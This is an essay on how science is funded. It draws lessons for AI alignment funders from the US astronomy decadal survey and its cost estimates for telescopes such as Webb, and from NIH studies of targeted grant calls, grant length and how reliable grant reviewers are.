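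The seventh and latest survey, the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), first came out in late 2021. NASA, NSF, the Department of Energy and the Air Force's research office paid for it.

### From 866 papers to one telescope

The survey began in late 2018 with the appointment of two co-chairs to lead a steering committee of 20. The organisers sought broad thinkers for the committee rather than advocates for particular missions. In early 2019 astronomers sent in 572 short papers on scientific questions, and that summer they sent another 294 on projects and the state of the profession. Each paper was read by at least one panel.

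There were 13 panels with 127 members. Six science panels each chose four questions for the decade and one area where discoveries seemed likely. Six programme panels then judged which telescopes and missions could answer the 24 questions, and the last panel studied the profession. Because the questions came first, advocates of a telescope had to show that it would answer a question other people had chosen. The choice of questions was not completely separate from the choice of projects, since NASA had already paid for detailed studies of four large missions and the science panels will have known about them.

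A contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, then estimated what the largest projects would cost. According to the National Academies, the contractor compares each part of a design with past projects, allows for the kinds of problems those projects had, and simulates the new project many times. It reports the cost that the project has a 70% chance of staying within. If a telescope cost $9 billion or less in 700 of 1,000 simulations, the estimate would be $9 billion.

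NASA had also asked a separate review team to put each of the four missions in a price range. The contractor's estimates were higher for all of them, most dramatically for LUVOIR-B:

| Proposed mission | NASA's review team | Aerospace Corporation | Minimum years to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUVOIR-B, an 8-metre telescope for planets and general astronomy | $8–10 billion | $17 billion | 20 |
| HabEx, a 4-metre telescope for the same purposes | $8–10 billion | $10.5 billion | 14 |
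| Origins, for far-infrared light | $6–8 billion | $10.6 billion | 15.5 |
| Lynx, for X-rays | $6–8 billion | $9 billion | 18.5 |

The steering committee recommended none of the four as proposed. The larger planet-hunting telescope would probably not launch before the late 2040s, and the smaller one might find too few planets. The committee instead recommended a telescope with a mirror of about 6 metres, large enough to study the atmospheres of about 25 potentially habitable planets, and estimated its cost at $11 billion.

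The contractor had not estimated the cost of that telescope. According to the National Academies, the committee took the spending pattern for LUVOIR-B and scaled it to the cost of the James Webb Space Telescope in 2020 dollars. It considered this cautious, partly because the new telescope could work at room temperature and Webb could not. But linear interpolation between the contractor's figures for the 4-metre and 8-metre designs gives nearly $14 billion for a 6-metre telescope. Costs may not rise linearly with size, and the two designs differ in other ways. Still, the cost estimate for the survey's biggest recommendation depended more on the committee's judgement than one would expect from the elaborate costing process.

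Under the committee's conditions, NASA would first spend about six years and $800 million on the technology and design, and would start building only if the project passed an independent review.

### How much the committee ranked

The programme panels made suggestions but did not rank projects. The steering committee ranked them, with the help of more than 20 all-day video meetings during the pandemic. It considered space and ground projects separately, and within each group it distinguished very large projects, preparation for future ones, and smaller work that keeps the field balanced. The ranking is only partial because the committee did not rank any of these categories above another.

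The committee's top priority among very large projects on the ground was a public share in two giant telescopes, costing $1.7 billion of the $5.1 billion total. It did not rank the next two projects, an observatory to study the afterglow of the Big Bang and a new radio array, against each other. In space, its top priority among smaller projects was a programme of missions to follow short-lived events such as collisions between neutron stars.

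The recommended NASA programme would cost about $23.5 billion through 2043, $150 million less than the committee expected to be available. That margin is under 1%, and it depends on the most optimistic budget NASA offered. A modest overrun on the $11 billion telescope would be several times larger than the margin.

### What the law requires of NASA

The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires NASA to commission these surveys periodically and to obtain independent cost estimates "whenever possible". NASA must also ask each survey committee to identify events, such as a large overrun or a scientific advance, that would justify re-examining the priorities. The U.S. Code's *Decadal results* requires NASA to "take into account" the current surveys when it submits the president's budget request. Another section requires an independent analysis of a project's lifetime cost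 and a report to Congress before NASA commits money to building anything expected to cost more than $250 million.

None of these provisions requires NASA to follow the ranking. The duty to take a survey into account is about as weak as the British duty to "have regard to" the Haldane principle. Congress can impose a stronger duty, as it did in November 2011, when a spending act ordered NASA to implement the recommendations of one recent survey.

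NSF has no equivalent duty under these provisions, and it has not always followed the surveys' advice. The 2010 survey urged it to choose quickly between two giant telescopes, the Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope. Physics Today reported that NSF chose neither and concentrated on the survey's top ground-based priority, now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. The next survey committee recommended that NSF join both telescope projects.

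### What individual scientists still choose

Scientists can study many questions with one telescope. The committee expected its 6-metre telescope to address two-thirds of the 24 questions directly, and astronomers will be able to compete for observing time with their own ideas. Ranking instruments therefore leaves scientists much freer to choose what they study than ranking research topics does.

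Scientists can also propose and lead whole missions. NASA's Explorers programme holds open competitions for small and medium-sized missions, and the survey assumed two of each per decade, plus four smaller opportunities. The committee asked NASA to use extra money for the new missions to study short-lived events, so that this targeted programme would not slow the open one. It also proposed a new class of mission, called a probe, which would cost at most $1.5 billion and launch about once a decade. The first probe must study either far-infrared light or X-rays, but the committee did not endorse a particular design.

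For mid-sized ground-based projects, the survey advised NSF to split $50 million a year among an open call, a call on subjects it had named, and a call for new instruments on existing telescopes. The committee did not set each call's share, preferring to let the number and quality of applications guide the division, somewhat as the European Research Council does between fields.

The National Academies also made NSF's grants to individual astronomers the top priority among the survey's basic research needs, recommending an increase that would reach $16.5 million a year by 2028. Such grants help pay for analysing telescope data, without which a telescope is a poor investment.

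These protections leave scientist-led missions with a fairly small share of the money. In the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017), a committee reported that missions NASA assigned directly to its own centres took 83% of its astrophysics spending on new missions, and missions chosen by competition took the other 17%. In planetary science, the assigned missions took 51%. The committee left each field's survey to decide the right balance.

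It also reported that smaller, scientist-led missions had run over budget by about the same percentage as large ones. But the same percentage overrun does more damage on a large mission. Ten per cent of an $11 billion telescope is $1.1 billion, nearly three-quarters of the cost of a probe.

### How Webb outgrew its ranking

Astronomers ranked the James Webb Space Telescope on the basis of a bad cost estimate. In the mid-1990s a committee led by the astronomer Alan Dressler proposed a 4-metre successor to the Hubble telescope for about $500 million, although Hubble had cost about $3 billion to build. NASA's administrator, Dan Goldin, then challenged astronomers to double the size of the mirror for the same money, and received a standing ovation.

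Science News' *Star Cents*, an investigation published while Webb was under construction, traces most of the later estimates. They cover somewhat different things and do not adjust for inflation, but the direction is clear:

| Date | Estimated cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $0.5 billion | Goldin's challenge |
| 2001 | $1 billion | Astronomers' decadal survey |
| 2003 | $2.2 billion | Preliminary design |
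| 2005 | $3.8 billion | Briefing for a new administrator |
| 2008 | $5 billion | NASA's formal commitment to build |
| 2010 | At least $6.5 billion | Independent investigation |
| After 2010 | $8.8 billion | New plan |

The 2001 survey ranked Webb first for the decade, according to PBS. Michael Turner, a cosmologist who served on the panel, later said that NASA had given a cost estimate "that no one in the community believed", but the panel had no other figure.

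Webb became a great scientific success, and astronomers might well have ranked it first at a cost of $8.8 billion. But the 2001 panel compared a $1 billion telescope with other uses of $1 billion, and once NASA had spent several billion, stopping looked worse than continuing.

Other missions paid for this. When Webb's managers ran short of money one year, they put off work until the next. Contractors stayed on the payroll longer, which doubled or tripled the labour cost of the delayed work. Webb took about 40% of the astrophysics division's money in 2010 and 2011. Aerospace America reported that in the 2013 budget year it cost more than all of NASA's other astrophysics programmes combined. The project most at risk was WFIRST, a telescope for studying dark energy and distant planets, which the 2010 survey had just made its top priority in space. Its team was soon looking for ways to cut the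 mission's cost from $1.6 billion to $1 billion.

AIP's *Independent Review Panel Lauds Technical Performance, Faults Management of Webb Space Telescope* (2010) reports that the investigators found little wrong with the engineering and criticized the budgeting and management. Ranking probably encouraged the low cost estimates too, because when only one or two missions can win in a decade, a team that gives an honest price may lose to one that doesn't. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, described the result as "a game of you lie and I'll swear to it".

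NASA's defenders can cite the *Powering Science* committee, which argued that the only valid cost estimate is the independent one NASA makes after a preliminary design review, because designs change so much before then. Measured from the 2008 commitment, Webb's cost rose by about 77%, rather than ninefold from early figures. This standard is fair to the engineers, but a decadal survey has to rank missions years before that review, when no such estimate exists.

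### The checks that followed

Since 2005 NASA has had to report to Congress if a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15%, or if a milestone is likely to slip by six months. In 2006 it adopted a policy of budgeting for a 70% chance of staying within cost and schedule. Webb's 2008 budget supposedly met that standard, yet the investigators concluded that the project had "no chance" of keeping to it. The accuracy of such a percentage depends on which risks are counted, and Webb's managers had left the money for known risks out of their request.

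The reforms seem to have helped. The Aerospace Corporation compared 42 missions from before and after the change and found smaller cost increases under the new policy. The company also developed the cost-estimating method, so it was not neutral, but Congress's auditors reached a similar view in 2016.

Independent estimates became part of the astronomy survey itself in 2010. *TRACE* (Persinger, 2019), a presentation by the contractor, reports that the contractor assessed eight space projects and nine ground-based ones for that survey. WFIRST shows the limits of this safeguard. An American intelligence agency gave NASA a larger telescope than the survey had planned for, NASA added an instrument for photographing planets, and the $1.6 billion mission became the Roman Space Telescope, with a ceiling of $3.5 billion. Later reviewers judged the new design more powerful. But the original mission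 had ranked high in 2010 partly because of its low cost and risk, and nobody ranked the new version against the alternatives.

Mid-decade reviews are supposed to catch such changes. The 2016 review found that unforeseen constraints had slowed work on the 2010 priorities (Fienberg, 2016, *Midterm Assessment of Astrophysics Decadal Survey Released*). *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy* (Thomas, 2016) emphasizes the pressure that the costly top projects put on medium-sized ones.

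The review of the current survey had only begun to recruit in the summer of 2026. NASA's *Call for Experts* (2026) asked for names by 13 July. The review's members may recommend ways to get more science from the agencies' budgets, but under the terms in the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey*, they should not alter the survey's scientific priorities or recommended missions. This stops scientists whose projects lost out from reopening every argument after five years. It also means the reviewers cannot move the $11 billion telescope down the list if its estimated cost rises to, say, $14 billion.

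### The survey in recent budgets

The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut NASA's science spending by nearly half and advanced only one of the two giant telescopes, the Giant Magellan Telescope, to final design. Congress rejected most of the NASA cut and directed NSF to advance both telescopes, as the survey had recommended. The survey probably helped by giving members of Congress a list that the whole field had endorsed, though members also want to protect observatories and NASA centres in their own states.

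The National Academies' *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026), a set of discussion points from March, gives a mixed picture of the other priorities. The committee welcomed NASA's decision to honour commitments such as its share of LISA, a European gravitational-wave mission that the 2010 survey had ranked highly. NASA had not yet selected the first probe, and the committee was concerned that staffing changes could make the survey harder to carry out. It also asked for more information on NSF's grants to individual astronomers, apparently unable to tell how they were faring more than four years after the survey had made them a top priority.

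### Which parts would work for alignment

Astronomers have to choose together because a space telescope can't be launched partly built. Alignment researchers seldom have to, because their projects are smaller and most can fail without holding up the rest. The price of the recommended telescope would cover about 18,000 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. Alignment research therefore has less need of a single ranking.

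Alignment researchers would also find it harder than astronomers do to agree on a ranked list. An astronomer whose preferred telescope loses can still apply to use the one that wins, but a researcher who thinks debate will never work as an alignment method gains little from twenty grants for debate. The Singapore Consensus leaves its list of research priorities unranked.

The survey was also slow and labour-intensive. It took about three years, while ARIA's director decided within two years that AI progress had overtaken much of his plan. The panels' discussions involved 141 people, equal to nearly a quarter of all full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2025.

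A much smaller survey could keep the astronomers' order of work. One panel would spend a few weeks writing a dozen questions, and a second would judge which proposals could answer them. Even this modest separation would have improved on AISI's process, in which the same team wrote the problem list and chose the shortlist.

Independent cost estimates would suit the few alignment projects that, like telescopes, are expensive and serve scientists with very different questions. Examples are a computing cluster for university researchers and a secure facility where outsiders could study companies' unreleased models. Cost estimates make little sense for an ordinary grant of £450,000, where it would be more useful to estimate how likely AI companies or automated researchers are to solve the problem before the project ends. Someone who neither wants the grant nor runs the programme should make that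 estimate.

Alignment funders could also copy the American rule of stating in advance what would reopen a decision. For instance, they might agree to stop inviting work on a benchmark once an ordinary commercial model passes it. Their reviewers would need more power than astronomy's mid-decade panels have, and would need to meet perhaps every six months. To give scientists some stability, changes could apply only to new grants, much as ARIA left its existing contracts unchanged.

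Finally, a funder that pays for both shared equipment and scientists' own projects should keep the two budgets separate. Suppose it has £100 million and plans to spend £60 million on a computing cluster and £40 million on open grants. If both come from one budget and the cluster costs 50% more than planned, the grants shrink to £10 million. With separate budgets, the cluster's managers would have to buy fewer chips instead.

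## The US National Institutes of Health and the cost of steering scientists

American astronomers agree on which telescopes to build, and each scientist then decides what to observe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, mostly funds separate projects, so to get more work on a neglected disease it has to persuade individual scientists to change what they study. Economists have used NIH records to estimate how much it costs to change scientists' direction. They have also tested how well reviewers pick projects, and whether scientists do better with funding that lasts longer and has fewer restrictions.

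### Open grants and targeted calls

NIH has 27 institutes and centres, many devoted to a disease or a part of the body. In the 2025 fiscal year it awarded more than $26.5 billion in research project grants, according to NIH (2026). Most of these are investigator-led. A scientist applies under a broad standing invitation, called a parent announcement, with any question that fits NIH's mission. A panel of outside scientists in the field scores the application, which then competes for one institute's money. For example, an application to study how bacteria cause disease might go to a panel on bacteria but compete for money from the National Cancer Institute.

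NIH's main form of targeted call is the "request for applications", which has reserved money and usually a single deadline and its own review panel. NIH's *Targeted Research* (2008) shows that such calls produced 22.0% of new research project grants in 2007, up from 12.1% in 1998. The share varies between institutes and over time. At the National Cancer Institute, 12.4% of the money awarded by competition in 2024 went to targeted calls.

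NIH's programme officers write the calls. They told the economist Kyle Myers that they look for "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH has no active grants. Congress also has some influence, because it regularly uses its spending bills to ask for research on particular diseases (Myers 2020, *The Elasticity of Science*). NIH staff tend to dilute these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

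In *The NOFO Graveyard*, Elizabeth Ginexi (2026) describes writing one such call during 22 years as a programme officer. Ginexi noticed that doctoral programmes in the behavioural and social sciences were not teaching students to handle large health datasets, a gap no single professor was likely to fix with an ordinary application. Ginexi spent years refining the idea, secured $2 million a year for five years and signed up 11 institutes. The call came out in 2019. Before 2025, an institute's director and its advisory council of outside experts could approve a call like this.

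### Fewer calls since 2025

In 2025 NIH began to cut its number of open funding announcements, which fell from more than 800 at the start of the year to fewer than 500 at the end. Jon Lorsch, its deputy director for research outside its own laboratories, defended the change in March 2026 in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026). He argued that narrow announcements discourage unexpected ideas, take up applicants' time and occasionally attract no applicants. He also thought they put early-career researchers at a disadvantage, because many cannot change direction quickly.

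Those figures include announcements from earlier years. New announcements fell much more steeply, from an average of 724 a year in 2023 and 2024 to 120 in 2025 and 17 in the first twelve weeks of 2026, by Ginexi's count. Her essays give inconsistent figures, 151 and 271, for how many planned announcements from 2025 never opened, but both exceed the number that did. In an earlier essay, *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026), she blames a new approval process. Political appointees at NIH and its parent department, and more recently the White House budget office, must now clear each announcement, which takes at least six months.

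NIH still uses targeted calls. For example, *Implementation Science to Advance HIV Prevention, Treatment, and Care* was open in October 2026. But NIH now publishes many of its interests in a list of "Highlighted Topics", on which scientists may apply through the parent announcements.

A second change gives institutes more room to steer after scientists have applied. About half of them used to set a "payline", a review score that was normally good enough for a grant, but they stopped relying on these in January 2026. NIH (2025) told institute directors to weigh the full reviews together with health priorities, the applicant's career stage, where the money would go and how much NIH funding the applicant already had. By August 2026 each institute had published topics it might consider when choosing what to fund, according to WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations* (2026).

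A larger share of NIH's grants may therefore be nominally investigator-led while the agency's priorities influence more of the funding decisions. Under the old system, a scientist who ignored every targeted call could still rely on a good score to win funding at many institutes. Now that scientist may lose to someone with a slightly worse score but a favoured topic, and applicants can't know beforehand how much the topic will count.

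### Measuring how far a scientist has to move

Myers studied calls from the 2000s, when NIH used them freely. He wanted to know how much more money a call must offer to attract a scientist whose past work is further from its subject.

To measure distance, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine built to suggest related articles. It compares the text of a call with the abstracts of a scientist's earlier papers. The similarity of documents a and b is a sum over every topic j that they might share:

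Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ

The weight w of a topic rises with how often the document uses it and falls with how common it is in the whole literature. The weight includes the factor √(1/fⱼ), where fⱼ is the topic's frequency in the literature. If both documents use a topic that appears in one article in 100, it adds four times as much to the score as an equally prominent topic that appears in one article in 25. Sharing the topic "dengue" therefore makes two papers look much more alike than sharing "cells" does.

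Myers then looked at how far NIH applicants' proposals were from their own past papers, and expressed distances in standard deviations of that distribution. His examples show what the units mean:

| Distance from past work | A virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys | An economist who has studied scale in drug discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer than average | A dengue vaccine in monkeys | The advantages of size in drug research |
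| Average next project | A DNA vaccine against the monkey form of HIV | Experience and alliances in drug research |
| One standard deviation further than average | A new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses | Medicare's effect on drug research |

One standard deviation is thus a modest change. The virologist who moves from the first row to the second still tests vaccines in monkeys.

### Separating the pull of money from the pull of the topic

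Scientists could see every call, and the calls differed in how much money they offered and how similar they were to each scientist's work. Myers could therefore compare how strongly each difference affected who applied. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that money attracted applicants, but similarity mattered far more. Being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

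A large call attracts more rivals than a small one, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. Myers's model accounts for this competition. A scientist's expected payoff from applying is V = W − C, where W is the expected benefit and C is the effort of preparing an application. W depends on the money available, the number of competitors the scientist expects and the similarity of the call. C also depends on similarity, since writing about a familiar subject takes less work.

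NIH also does not choose subjects at random. If it offers the most money for the topics scientists like least, money will seem to influence scientists less than it does, and the estimated cost of getting them to change topics will be too high. Myers reduced this problem by comparing calls within the same broad scientific area, institute and year, but couldn't remove it completely because topics within an area may still differ in appeal.

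Myers found that quadrupling the expected funding would make up for a project being one standard deviation further from a scientist's past work. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the difference at an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year, since four times that amount is $1.33 million. In the abstract of the final paper, Myers says only that even a small move takes "a substantial amount of funding".

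However, Myers (2020) also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. The 2018 draft had found the two kinds of grant about equal. In both versions, much of a targeted call's benefit comes from attracting able scientists who were already close to the subject. Highlighted Topics will probably work the same way, but they are unlikely to draw scientists far from their current research, because they come without a dedicated call.

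### An example for alignment

Suppose a complexity theorist has a one-in-four chance of winning a £200,000 grant to work on a question close to her last paper. The expected value of applying is £50,000. A government wants her to work instead on a question about AI debate that is one standard deviation further from that paper. By Myers's estimate, its grant would need an expected value of £200,000 to attract her. The government could offer £800,000 at the same odds, or £400,000 with a one-in-two chance.

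A £10 million fund could pay for 50 grants of £200,000 but only 12 of £800,000. Some of the extra money would still be useful, since a theorist could hire people with it. But if the fund offers everyone £800,000, it also pays that much to scientists who would have done the work for £200,000. Improving applicants' odds of winning a grant may be cheaper than raising the amount, for example by asking for a short outline first and inviting full proposals only from people with a good chance.

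The factor of four applies to alignment only if, among other things, changing subject is about as hard for an AI researcher or mathematician as it is for a biologist. A virologist who changes subject may need new machines, and a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A theorist mostly needs time to read, and an experimenter who already trains language models can use the same chips to study deception, so the factor could be well below four for both.

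Grant money would also have to be as attractive as it is in medicine. University biologists depend on grants to run their laboratories, while a machine-learning professor may have offers from companies that no public fund could match, which would raise the factor. But some people would accept less money to work on alignment because they think it is important. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications without paying unusually large grants, but the total does not show how far any applicant would have had to move from their existing research.

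The estimate also comes from a period when scientists had better prospects with their own ideas. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number who won NIH's standard research grant fell 24%, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. The drop probably had more to do with the administration telling NIH to pay for more multi-year grants in full at the start than with the shortage of targeted calls. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year then takes $2.5 million from one year's budget instead of $500,000, which leaves less for other applicants. Scientists who are unlikely to win funding for their own ideas may accept less money to change subject.

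Myers's figure applies to small moves. If the same ratio held for each further step, a move of two standard deviations would take 16 times the money, and a move of three would take 64 times. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that a fund should not expect money alone to turn a virologist into an interpretability researcher.

### Longer and freer grants

Funders can instead choose promising scientists and give them time. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appointed its "investigators" for five years at a time, usually renewed the first appointment, and let them change direction without asking permission. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

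*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–95 and compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but mostly relied on NIH. The economists estimated each person's probability of an HHMI appointment from their record, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who were most similar to the appointees.

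HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. More successes and more failures are what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

The weights can only correct for what appears in the records. Two biologists might have identical publication lists, but one might also have an unpublished result that impresses HHMI's panel. If she later publishes a famous paper, the estimated effect of HHMI's money will include a success that was already on its way. HHMI's investigators also got more money and prestige than the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer grants or freedom.

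The science blog Nintil says the effect is so large that it may not be real. It adds that HHMI funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself was unsure how well the model would work on a larger scale.

Myers and Tham (2023) give another reason for caution. They offered academics hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths and asked how each would change their research. Only those with tenure said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks, and most effects were small. Researchers were also very reluctant to give up money for more time. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what winners do. They studied intentions while Azoulay studied published papers, so neither set of findings refutes the other.

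An alignment fund could settle much of this by choosing fellows at random. If it had 40 strong applicants and enough money for 20 five-year fellowships, it could select 20 by lottery and give the rest ordinary grants of the same annual value. Random selection would make the two groups similar, even in ways that records don't capture. The fund would need to wait several years for an answer, but a study using matched records would also take years and give a weaker answer.

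### Can reviewers tell which projects will succeed?

NIH depends on reviewers for both open and targeted grants. The largest study of their judgement is *Big names or big ideas* (2015), by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which covers more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compares each grant's review score with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

Better scores were associated with better results, even among scientists with similar publication histories, past grants, institutions and career stages. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents, according to the abstract cited in beSpacific's *Big names or big ideas*. The economist Lars Lefgren told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

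Elizabeth Pier and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They asked 43 experienced cancer researchers to review 25 real applications using NIH's procedure. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer together than their scores for different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about the applications' strengths and weaknesses, and about what score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

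Both studies can be right because they looked at different pools of proposals. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in Pier's study, some after revision, so none were hopeless. The grants Li and Agha studied were all funded too, but they spanned 28 years and a much wider range of scores.

A hypothetical example shows how much the range of proposal quality can affect agreement between reviewers. Suppose the true quality of proposals in a broad pool has a variance of 1, and each reviewer's personal taste and mistakes add a variance of 4. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If only the strong proposals are kept and the variance in quality shrinks to 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 4), or about 0.02, even though the reviewers are as perceptive as before. A study of 25 proposals could not distinguish that correlation from zero.

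Averaging also makes scores more reliable. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the average scores of two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.71, compared with only 0.43 for panels of three. And in a sample of 130,000 grants, even a weak link between scores and results is easy to detect.

Later criticism supports this reading. In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 of Li and Agha's grants with scores in the best 20%, and found that scores within that group poorly predicted which grants would be productive. In *When zero may not be zero* (2021), Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed that measured agreement between reviewers can fall to zero simply because a study includes only the better proposals.

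Reviewers can probably be trusted to remove weak proposals, then, but not to rank the best ones, and most of the hard decisions in a competitive fund are among the best ones. AISI, for example, funded 60 of the 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist, and another equally good panel might well have chosen a rather different 60. NIH's old paylines treated small differences in score as more precise than they were, so dropping the paylines was reasonable. A funder still needs some way to choose among close proposals, such as a tie-breaking rule published before applications open, or a lottery. Applicants can check either of these more easily than a director's sense of priorities.

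Unusual ideas need separate protection. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel proposals are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that average reviewers' scores tend to reject them.

Li and Agha's result is also less reassuring for alignment than for medicine, because counts of papers, citations and patents do not separate gains in safety from gains in capability.

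### Paying people to switch and training new ones

The switching costs Myers measured build up over a career. An established scientist has equipment, staff, collaborators and a reputation in one subject, while a doctoral student has little of this to lose. A government that wants more alignment researchers can pay professors to change fields or recruit people before they have chosen one.

Ginexi's training programme gives a rough idea of the second cost. It had a budget of $10 million for its first five years and has trained over 100 students, or about $100,000 per student, though a later budget may have covered some of them because NIH renewed the programme in 2024. On the 2018 estimate, $1 million would move one established scientist one standard deviation for one year. This comparison makes training look like better value than it is, because the $1 million also pays for a laboratory's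 research, while a student may take years to produce anything important or may leave for industry. Nobody has published a comparison between the programme's students and similar students who did not take part.

Training is also slow. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in about 2032, and AI may be very different by then. People who are finishing a doctorate or have just started a postdoc seem a better target, because they already know how to do research and most have not yet built a laboratory around one subject. But they can easily miss out on funding. AONL reports that among NIH applicants within ten years of their degree, the share who won a standard grant fell from 26% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. NIH has since tried to help them, and in October 2026 it announced a record number of early-career grants (NIH, 2026).

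New researchers need supervisors, however, and such a small field has few to spare. This is the best reason to pay some established scientists to switch. A professor who moves into alignment brings a group of students and can train more each year. A fund would get the most for its money from professors whose work is already close to alignment, such as specialists in formal verification or learning theory, and its grants could include places for students.

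Removing an obstacle can cost less than paying people to overcome it. Myers cites research by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that after a leading scientist in a field of medicine died unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields moved in without being offered extra money, apparently because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. In alignment, the obstacle is more often a lack of access to the leading AI models. If a government can negotiate that access once for every grant holder, it may not have to offer four times the money.
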